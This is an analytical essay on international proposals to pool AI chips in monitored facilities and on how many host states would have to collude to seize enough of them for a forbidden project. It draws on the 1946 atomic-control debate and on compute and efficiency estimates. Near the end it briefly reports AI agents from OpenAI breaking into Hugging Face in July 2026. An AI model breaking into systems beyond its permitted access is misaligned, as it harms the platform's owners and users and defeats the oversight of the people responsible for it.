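# Collusion among host states to seize dispersed AI compute

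## Pooled AI chips and the states that host them

Some proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence would gather the world's specialised AI chips into declared, monitored facilities, so that inspectors could confirm that nobody uses them to build forbidden systems. The state hosting a facility would control the local police, soldiers and power lines, and could one day expel the inspectors and use the chips itself. Dividing the chips among several states is one possible protection, because each state may then hold too few for a dangerous project. But states could combine their shares, so the protection depends on how many would have to join in and which of them plausibly would.

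No pool of AI chips under international monitoring currently exists. Both the pool and the idea of improving it by spreading the chips over several countries are only proposals.

### Computing power as the thing to guard

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The total for a training run is its training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a four followed by 24 zeros) for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025.

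Chips differ in speed, so people who count them need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A newer chip that does twice the work counts as two. At the low numerical precision that suits AI work, an H100 can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps half of that out of it. The arithmetic of a training run is then short:

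training compute ≈ number of H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × seconds of running time

Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. In theory, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. Real training jobs do not divide so neatly among chips, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

Training also takes algorithms and data, but these are information that someone can copy onto a drive and carry over a border. Chips are physical objects. They are expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and have few other uses at that price, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues base their whole verification scheme on these facts and on the small number of companies in the chip supply chain, which makes new production fairly easy to track.

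Large collections of chips can also be detected by their size and electricity use. A site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, and below 100 the search may become very difficult. Chips are therefore the part of AI development that outsiders can best count and guard. But better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result, so the same number of chips becomes more dangerous over time.

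### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed plan for pooling chips is a model treaty, which Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in full with commentary. The institute is an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) would lead to human extinction if built with anything like present methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council. The coalition would halt progress toward superintelligence until such systems could be made safe, which might take decades.

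The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1 exceeds it. The draft would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms could offset a limit on compute.

The draft's article on consolidation would make the limits checkable by forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would have to run for two years to reach the banned scale, and very few private individuals own that many, so the rule would leave hobbyists alone. The drafters concede that groups of chips this small will be hard to find, and they treat the figure as a best guess that the parties might later lower.

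Consolidation would leave most of the computing power where it is. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, provided that they accepted oversight from their own government and an international inspectorate. Only smaller collections of chips might have to move to a bigger site, and their owners could keep using them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. The drafters chose physical consolidation for lack of a better option, because today's chips don't have the security features that outsiders would need to supervise them reliably from afar. In late 2025 the drafters thought that robust versions of these features were two to five years away.

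If the big sites stay put, the pooled chips will be where data centres already are, mostly in a few countries, which matters a good deal for the problem of seizure. Permission to stay put does not require chips to be spread out, so an agreement meant to place them in third countries or cap any one state's share would need a further rule.

### Where diplomacy stands

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, but the US and China have since begun talking about AI. They held a first dialogue during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua,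 *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Neither Xinhua nor Berkowitz mentions limits on training or shared custody of chips.

Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would cover sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting was cordial, but Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects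 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke there against global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety.

In an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the two presidents had reached an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. He also defended that week's new American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. A government that is restricting a rival's access to its chips, even in third countries, is not close to putting them under joint supervision. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

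Researchers are studying how the United States and China could check each other's claims about their AI, a step that would come before pooling chips. The Safe AI Forum, which supports international dialogue on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on November 24. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and discusses three approaches to checking a claim, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It describes some of the available mechanisms as more mature than others and recommends more research and testing before anyone settles on an arrangement.

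### What monitoring cannot stop

Suppose, though, that a pool existed and the monitoring worked. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors who question staff and examine hardware at laboratories and data centres would make it extremely hard to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed. That seems right, and such inspections would be valuable against anyone trying to cheat in secret. They would do much less against a government that no longer cares about being noticed, because inspectors can report within minutes that soldiers have entered a building but can't keep them out.

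Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement's methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. The draft responds to open violations with diplomacy and sanctions, then, if necessary, with other ways of disrupting the project. Consolidating the chips makes enforcement easier because other states would know exactly which buildings to shut down, and the draft allows chips to be destroyed if a party persists in violating it. But consolidation also helps the violator, because the chips are already installed, powered and connected.

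The draft's commentary considers the objection that leaving chips in existence would give too little warning of a violation. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a state that wanted to defy the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others ample time to intervene. A state with working data centres on its soil could start almost at once. The drafters accept this risk to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce, would stop "rogue states". That phrase suggests a small offender facing a united coalition, which fits less well if the offender is the United States or China, because each would host many chips and be one of the two chief enforcers.

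The worry that a host might seize the chips predates the draft. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains why some Americans wanted to keep advanced chips within a small group of allies. Much of their reasoning came from a June 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the infrastructure for the next Manhattan Project should be controlled by a Middle Eastern dictatorship. On this view, data centres in countries such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates would make models and secrets easier to steal, and the local government could even seize the buildings if its officials believed that a major breakthrough was near.

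Winter-Levy granted that this might sound far-fetched, but answered that AI infrastructure had not yet become the strategic prize Aschenbrenner expected. Once it had, Egypt's 1956 seizure of the Suez Canal and the nationalisation of British and American oil interests in Iran and Saudi Arabia would become relevant parallels.

These cases show that states do seize foreign-owned assets on their soil when they stand to gain enough. They are a weaker guide to how long a state would need to hold seized chips. An oilfield or a canal produces its value over decades, so the state that takes it has to withstand pressure for decades. Chips become outdated quickly, but a state that wanted them for one decisive project might need to hold them for only a few months.

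Aschenbrenner's argument implied that AI compute should be built at home or in closely allied countries. That makes sense for the United States acting alone, but it does not help when rivals share a pool of chips, because they disagree about which locations are safe. The United States considers chips in Texas safe, while China sees them as already in the hands of the state most able to misuse them, and the reverse is true of chips in China.

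### Spreading the pool

A different remedy is to make sure that no single state has enough AI chips on its own. American planners applied the same idea to atomic plants in 1946. There seems to be no published calculation of how many states would then have to collude to seize enough chips, so the terms below are working definitions and the numbers are illustrative.

The pool is all the AI chips in monitored facilities under an agreement, and T is its size in H100-equivalents. A host state is any state with part of the pool on its territory, whoever owns the chips. A seizure happens when a host takes control of those chips in violation of the agreement. The other parties fear breakout, the use of seized chips for a forbidden AI project before anyone can stop it. The response time runs from the seizure until other states halt the use of the chips, by whatever means, so early detection shortens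 it only if someone acts on the warning.

In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 H100-equivalents, Xenia hosts 45,000, Ystad 35,000 and Zembla 20,000. The forbidden project takes a fixed amount of computing, and finishing it within the other hosts' response time requires at least 60,000 chips. This minimum is the breakout scale, B. No host reaches it alone. A decisive coalition is a set of hosts whose chips together reach breakout scale. Xenia and Ystad form one with 80,000 chips, as do Xenia and Zembla with 65,000, but Ystad and Zembla have only 55,000. The coalition threshold, k, is the number of hosts in the smallest decisive coalition, which here is two.

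If the other states take twice as long to respond, the project can run for twice as long and needs only half as many chips, 30,000. Xenia and Ystad each have at least that many, so the threshold drops from two hosts to one even though no chips have moved. If the other states instead respond in half the original time, the project needs 120,000 chips, which is more than the whole pool contains, so even all three hosts together would fail.

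Spreading chips across sites protects them from seizure by a state only if the sites are under governments that act independently. If Xenia scattered its 45,000 chips over thirty sites, a fire or a gang of thieves could do less harm, but its government could still order all thirty sites seized at once. Similarly, a threshold of two colluding states would offer little reassurance if Xenia and Ystad were close allies, or if Xenia could tell Zembla what to do.

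## What makes a seizure decisive

In the example of Xenia, Ystad and Zembla, a group of hosts could break out once it held 60,000 chips. A chip count is one of several ways to judge whether a seizure would succeed. American planners who faced the same problem with atomic plants in 1946 relied mostly on a different test, and the choice of test affects where the chips should go.

### Three tests

A placement of chips passes the absolute test against a group of hosts if their chips together fall short of breakout scale, B, regardless of how many chips other states hold. It passes the relative test if the states outside the group keep at least as many chips as the group has. It passes the timing test if other states can stop the forbidden project before the seizers finish it.

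Suppose the project takes 6 million chip-days of work and other states need 100 days to stop it. A group then finishes in 6 million days divided by the number of chips it seizes. With 60,000 chips, it finishes in exactly 100 days, which is why B is 60,000.

| Hosts that seize | Chips seized | Chips left outside | Days to finish | Absolute test | Relative test | Timing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
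| Xenia | 45,000 | 55,000 | 133 | pass | pass | pass |
| Ystad and Zembla | 55,000 | 45,000 | 109 | pass | fail | pass |
| Xenia and Zembla | 65,000 | 35,000 | 92 | fail | fail | fail |
| Xenia and Ystad | 80,000 | 20,000 | 75 | fail | fail | fail |

Ystad and Zembla together have more chips than Xenia, so they fail the relative test, but they would finish nine days too late to benefit. If other states need 200 days instead of 100, Xenia can break out alone, even though the other two still have more chips.

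The relative test also puts no limit on the size of the pool. If every host had twice as many chips, the proportions would stay the same, but Xenia would have 90,000 chips and could finish in 67 days. Two rivals with half the chips each would pass the relative test however large the pool, even if either could break out alone.

### The American plan of 1946

At the start of 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to develop a policy on international control. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, advised the committee. Their findings came out in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

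The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report concluded that inspectors could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons while nations went on running the plants that made bomb material. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium supplies and operate all the dangerous plants. Nations and companies could still do research and run safer reactors under licence. Any uranium mine or production plant outside the Authority would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended.

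But the Authority's plants would still have to be located in some nation's territory. The consultants thought its charter should probably include a plan for placing plants and stockpiles to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. This would guard against a sudden seizure by one nation, and against the collapse of the Authority or the United Nations. The choice of countries to host dangerous plants would depend on security, though each host could choose the site within its borders to suit its economy. Countries might bid against each other for the safer power plants.

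The consultants did not expect guards to defend a plant against its host country, and thought a United Nations garrison could be little more than a token. The real protection, they wrote, was that other nations would have similar plants and materials within their own borders, so a seizure need not put them at a disadvantage. They applied this relative test to their own country too. As long as the main atomic sites, Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, were all in the United States, other nations could rely only on American good intentions or on secret atomic programmes of their own.

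They also used the absolute test, though less prominently. The Authority would keep its stocks of dangerous material as small as sensible engineering allowed and, where possible, "denature" them, which meant treating them to make them unsuitable for bombs. A nation that seized a stockpile would then get little that it could quickly turn into weapons.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a nation would need a year or more after seizing the atomic plants to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. The seizure would clearly warn other nations, which could spend that year preparing. The report's chapter on the transition to international control says the United States would have time to take over the plants on its own soil and prepare for atomic warfare. Other nations would therefore respond to a seizure with seizures of their own, and an arms race would follow from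 a roughly equal start.

The consultants described only seizures by a single nation. They expected that other nations might respond "alone or in concert", but did not work out what would happen if several hosts seized their plants together. If two of five equal hosts seize their plants, the other three can match them, but if three do, only two are left. A balance between individual nations therefore protects against collusion by at most half the hosts, or by fewer if the colluders have the bigger plants.

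The balance would also take years to establish, because the Authority would begin with raw materials and building plants in other countries would be slow. The consultants reassured American readers that the United States would still have such plants on its territory throughout the transition, and so would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. Because of that American advantage, the placement would fail the relative test for the Soviet Union until the transition was over.

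### The debate at the United Nations

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to negotiate for the United States. Baruch combined the committee's proposals with his own views and presented the result to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress). An index to the Commission's papers lists quotas for sales or leases among the subjects of the American proposal. These quotas would govern what nations received from the Authority, whereas a strategic balance would need limits on what each nation hosted.

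The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) defined seizure as the open removal of declared peaceful activities from the control agency's effective authority. It distinguished seizure from secret diversion, which inspectors could hope to catch.

The commission's scientific and technical committee ranked seizures by how close the material was to a weapon. Stocks of concentrated nuclear fuel were the worst loss, because a small plant could quickly turn them into bombs. Plants that produced the fuel came next. Mines would help only a nation that also had a fuel-producing plant. The committee saw value in spreading stocks and plants widely, but for a different reason than Lilienthal's board. Dispersal and small stocks would reduce how much a single seizure could capture. This argument rests on the absolute test, and it would still hold if the other countries had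 no intention of racing.

The commission considered seizure only in a preliminary way. It called the main questions political and doubted that any technical measure would stop a nation determined on aggression, although some might reduce what the aggressor gained. It listed dispersal for later study, along with the idea of damaging or destroying plants before anyone could seize them.

The argument over the veto affected the timing test more directly. The commission recommended that no state be able to use a veto to escape the consequences of a deliberate violation, and added that a grave violation might justify self-defence under the UN Charter. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, insisted in March 1947 that only the Security Council, where his country had a veto, could punish violators. Under that rule, a permanent member that seized the plants on its soil could have blocked the council's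 response, leaving the other states to act without the council or not at all.

The Soviet government had its own plan, which began with a convention banning atomic weapons. Parties would destroy their stocks within three months of its entry into force, and inspectors would check compliance. At the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), Gromyko gave his government's objections to the American proposal, the Baruch plan. One was that it had a detailed programme for controlling raw materials but no date for controlling the plants that made nuclear fuel. The American government had reasons for moving in stages, but the imbalance was real, because other countries would open their mines to the Authority while the most dangerous plants were still in the United States.

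He also worried about who would run the Authority. A newspaper report from March 1947, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, quotes him as telling the council that a majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill. He was more specific at the 1948 meeting. According to the official record, he described the Baruch plan as "a sort of international trust" under American control, in which American financial and industrial monopolies would give the orders. Fear of an American-led majority was therefore part of the Soviet government's stated case.

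The voting made that fear plausible. When the commission adopted its second report in September 1947, the United States, France, China and others voted for it, the Soviet Union voted against it and Poland abstained (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *United Nations Atomic Energy News*, 1947). Even a friendlier majority might not have satisfied the Soviet Union. In a private exchange described by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control. One conversation doesn't prove what Soviet leaders thought, but this one is consistent with Gromyko's public refusal in 1947 to let a control authority interfere in a state's economic life.

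These objections show that strategic balance depends on which hosts would act together, as well as on how the plants are divided. If the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union had equal atomic plants, each would hold a fifth of the total. But if the Soviet government expected the other four to act together, it would see four fifths of the plants in hostile hands. Writing the locations into the charter, as Lilienthal's board suggested, would have stopped a majority from moving the plants later, but it would not have made the hosts independent of one another.

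The idea was never tried. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission acknowledged a stalemate, and the United States proposed suspending the commission's work. At a UN Security Council meeting that June, Dmitry Manuilsky of the Ukrainian Soviet republic called this an attempt to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions against atomic weapons. Wu recounts that the talks stopped in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had exploded its own nuclear device and the United States no longer had a monopoly to share.

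### Answering a seizure with a race

If the relative test were applied to AI chips, a seizure by Xenia would be tolerable because Ystad and Zembla can start the same project on their own chips. In the first version of the example, they have 55,000 chips between them to Xenia's 45,000, so they look well placed. Whether they would win depends on when they start and whether they cooperate.

Xenia needs 133 days. Ystad and Zembla need 109 days if they run a single project, so they have 24 days to notice the seizure, jointly decide to abandon the agreement too, and start. If they don't trust each other enough to combine their chips, Ystad needs 171 days and Zembla 300, so Xenia finishes before either of them. Most of the chips are outside Xenia, but this helps the outsiders in a race only if they can quickly become partners in a forbidden project, which would be hard for governments that may be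 rivals.

Whether a seizure is decisive also depends on how much a rival gains by coming second. In 1946, a country that got its bombs a few months after its enemy could still threaten to retaliate, provided it survived those months, and the consultants expected the first year of production to yield too few weapons to matter much. Advanced AI might be similar. If the forbidden system gave its owner better weapons designs or a stronger economy, a rival could limit the damage by building a similar system soon afterwards. A government that knew this might decide that a seizure was not worth the trouble.

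But the first system might instead sabotage the other project, or speed up further AI research so much that the lead kept growing. The outsiders would then lose even with as many chips as the seizers. Nobody can say in advance which case would apply, and an agreement that relied on the relative test would depend on it being the milder one.

The relative test works even less well if the danger comes from the system itself, as Scher and colleagues fear. If they are right, a second project adds another chance of the same catastrophe instead of offsetting the first, and racing gives both teams a reason to skip precautions. Lilienthal's board could treat matching as protection because a bomb does nothing until someone decides to use it. People who worry mainly about a hostile government controlling advanced AI can still see some merit in matching, but those who worry about losing control of the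 AI should see almost none.

The delay of a year or more does not easily apply to chips either, because it came from the slow industrial work of turning the output of seized plants into weapons. With seized chips, most of the delay would be the time needed to run the computation. The technical committee ranked concentrated fuel as more dangerous to lose than a plant. In much the same way, a data centre that holds an advanced trained model may be more dangerous to lose than one without such a model, because the seizers would have less work left to do.

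### Putting response time into the absolute test

The absolute test avoids the gamble on a race, and the definition of breakout scale already includes a time limit. Without one, even 1,000 chips could finish the 6-million-chip-day project in about 16 years. B is the work that the project requires divided by the response time:

B = work in chip-days ÷ response time in days

This makes the absolute and timing tests equivalent, which is why the two columns agree in every row of the table. The number of chips each coalition holds is then enough to determine which coalitions could succeed. The realistic size of B has to be calculated separately, and it depends on the project and on how quickly other states would act.

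The relative test cannot give such a clear answer because it requires assumptions about which outsiders would join forces, how soon they would start and what finishing second would be worth to them. It also measures how many chips outsiders host, but stopping a seizure depends on the ability to cut off power, impose sanctions or destroy the chips, which a country can have without hosting any.

No single value of B fits every group of seizers, because the response time depends on who they are. Other states might shut down a small host's data centres within weeks, but they would hesitate far longer before attacking those of a nuclear power. If two major powers seized their chips together, there might be nobody able and willing to stop them. That coalition would have more time than a group of weak hosts, so its B would be lower. A placement that looks safe with B at 60,000 could fail against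 the strongest hosts, whose B might be 30,000. A cautious planner would therefore set B by the slowest response that any likely group of seizers would face.

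## How many chips a breakout needs

The project of 6 million chip-days in the example was invented. A more realistic breakout scale starts from C, the training compute of the system that the seizers want. Dividing C by u, the useful work one chip does in a second, and by t, the response time in seconds, gives the number of chips:

B = C ÷ (u × t)

This is the earlier formula with the work measured in FLOP instead of chip-days.

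For an H100 working with 8-bit (low-precision) numbers, u is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, half the chip's peak. As a check, the draft agreement's definition of a chip cluster, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), puts 16 H100s at 15,840 trillion FLOP per second, also half their 8-bit peak. At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, which matches the drafters' commentary. One H100 does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the invented project would be a training run of roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

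Real seizers would probably get less out of each chip. If they trained with 16-bit numbers, the H100's peak would halve and B would double. Chips also break down. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites 419 hardware failures that Meta reported in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a group of 12,900 would have a failure about every four hours, and the seizers would need technicians willing to keep repairing the chips. But a planner trying to prevent a breakout should err toward assuming competent seizers.

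### From training compute to chips

The formula gives these values of B, in H100-equivalents, for three response times:

| Training compute | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | What the level means in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,650 | 390 | 130 | The draft agreement's ban; less than DeepSeek-R1 took |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 16,500 | 3,900 | 1,300 | Extra duties under the EU's AI Act; about half of GPT-4 |
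| 10²⁶ FLOP | 165,000 | 38,600 | 12,900 | More than most Claude models of 2026 took |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,650,000 | 386,000 | 129,000 | A critic of tighter rules puts leading models here |

The two lower levels are well behind the frontier. Besides DeepSeek-R1, Scher and colleagues list gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released openly, at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rahman gives estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (2023) and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 (2025).

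The current frontier is harder to identify because companies usually keep these numbers secret. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's training figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP while arguing against a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

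Anthropic's figure is the better evidence because the company knows its own training runs, but "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a user of the forum LessWrong, pointed out in the discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's strongest models could still have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guessed around 3 × 10²⁶ for one of them and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a future model. If the first guess is right, copying that training run in 90 days would take about 38,600 chips.

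Nobody knows how much training compute makes a system dangerous, and proposals for AI agreements differ widely on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, four of which named a hard limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Moving from the lowest limit to the highest changes B by a factor of a thousand, whereas cutting the response time from 90 days to a week changes it by a factor of 13. The paper puts the world's stock of AI chips at 20.2 million, citing the research group Epoch AI. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than a thousandth of those chips.

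### How fast the figure falls

As algorithms and data improve, B falls. The most useful estimate of how fast comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests to place every model on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as follows:

capability = k × log F + b

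The number k measures the benefit of adding compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe but differ in compute, so they could estimate k from the models' scores. It averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

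A sixfold yearly gain halves B about every 4.6 months. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ after about 15 months, so the seizers' requirement moves up one row of the table.

The central estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on k, and the three Llama families gave quite different values for k. The plausible range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. Ho and colleagues got about ninefold when they looked only at the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold.

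The next table assumes a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and a response time of 90 days. The slowest rate is one Rahman uses for a world with a ban on AI research.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for B to halve | B now | B after 1 year | B after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 12,900 | 2,100 | 60 |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 12,900 | 4,300 | 480 |
| 1.5 times | 20.5 months | 12,900 | 8,600 | 3,800 |

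Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with continued rapid gains, though it doesn't include a yearly rate. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected progress to speed up as AI systems took over more of the research on algorithms. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the one it previously supported.

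The LessWrong user backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If new algorithms have made training three times as efficient, matching a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP still takes 10²⁶ FLOP. The objection is fair for now, but it holds only until the next few threefold gains arrive.

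### How much a research ban would help

Nobody has measured how much the draft agreement's restrictions on AI research would slow the fall in B. After corresponding with the drafters, Rahman assumed that efficiency would still improve by 50% each year, compared with a threefold gain today. At that rate, B would take about 20 months to halve. Rahman's assumption is a judgment about how much research would continue despite the ban, and Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans as a question for future work.

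The cap on training runs might itself slow algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave a modest benefit that was about the same at every scale. They concluded that much of the measured progress in algorithms depended on growing training runs. Their test models were tiny, with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, so the conclusion about large models is an extrapolation.

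*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, if training runs stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too. The paper also offers another explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers may have produced algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger runs. Under a cap, they might look for algorithms that work well at small scale instead.

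Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction is probably small because companies likely compare each new model with a recent one, so compute has had little time to grow between them. In an example with invented numbers, holding compute fixed reduces a gain of about threefold to 2.5-fold. If he is right, a cap on training would slow the fall in B only a little.

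An agreement that relies on limiting scale has a further problem, because its cap would bind researchers before a seizure but not the seizers afterwards. An algorithm that brings little benefit at 10²⁴ FLOP might bring a great deal at 10²⁶, and seizers with enough chips could use it at that scale immediately. However, nobody would have tested it at that scale, so they might waste part of the response time on a failed run.

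Slower progress also makes long projects more worthwhile. Today a training run that lasts longer than about 4.5 months tends to be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. Rahman calculates that under the draft agreement's restrictions, the longest worthwhile run would be about two years. If nobody stopped them, seizers could sensibly use all of that time, and would then need only about 1,600 chips for 10²⁶ FLOP. A ban on research therefore works best alongside a fast response.

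### When B becomes small

Koopmanschap and Barten studied how enforcement weakens as the compute required for a violation shrinks. They divided enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect undeclared chips to become the weak point. Inspectors can check monitored chips one by one, and only a few companies can make new ones, but a small data centre looks much like any other building.

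A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has unusual cooling equipment for a building of its size. In one test, software that searched satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the number of chips needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP falls from 12,900 to below 10,000 within two months, below 1,000 in about 17 months and below 100 in under three years. Long before then, a government might prefer building a hidden cluster to seizing declared chips. A hidden project could run until someone found it, possibly much longer than 90 days, so it would need even fewer chips. Spreading the declared pool over more countries would not prevent this.

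A host state could also add hidden chips to the ones it seizes. A thousand hidden chips would help little if a breakout needs 60,000, but they would be half of the total if it needs 2,000. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

The paper's case for confidence about monitored chips does not carry over to a seizure. The paper argues that, in the worst case, an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, but after a seizure the host's soldiers would control that point. The paper also explicitly leaves aside how other states should respond once they detect a violation, and for a breakout that response determines t.

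### Running copies instead of training

Host states that seized the chips may not need to train an AI model, because the draft agreement would let monitored data centres keep running existing models. The states could remove any restrictions the operators had imposed and run many copies of the models at once to write software, attack computer networks or do AI research.

The chips could support roughly 20 copies for every H100, if the model uses 100 billion parameters at a time. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes about two operations for every parameter in use, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for this model. If an H100 manages 2 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second at this work, a fifth of its rate in training because it often has to wait for its memory, it produces 1,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 20 copies working at 50 tokens a second each. In practice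 each copy would run on a group of chips, since a large model does not fit on one.

On these assumptions, 5,000 chips could run 100,000 copies. For this route, B depends on how many copies the seizers need:

B = copies needed ÷ copies per chip

A bigger model or longer documents could cut the number of copies per chip severalfold, so the figure of 20 is only illustrative.

Stopping a training run on day 89 of 90 could still prevent most of the harm, because an unfinished run may be of little use. Copies of a trained model, however, start producing useful work on the first day. If the whole task took 9 million copy-days, 100,000 copies would need 90 days, but other states that stopped them after a week would still face the results of 700,000 copy-days of work. For some tasks, such as finding weaknesses in another country's power grid, that might be enough.

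Limits on training compute are a poor guide to this danger. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied only on the 10²⁶ threshold.

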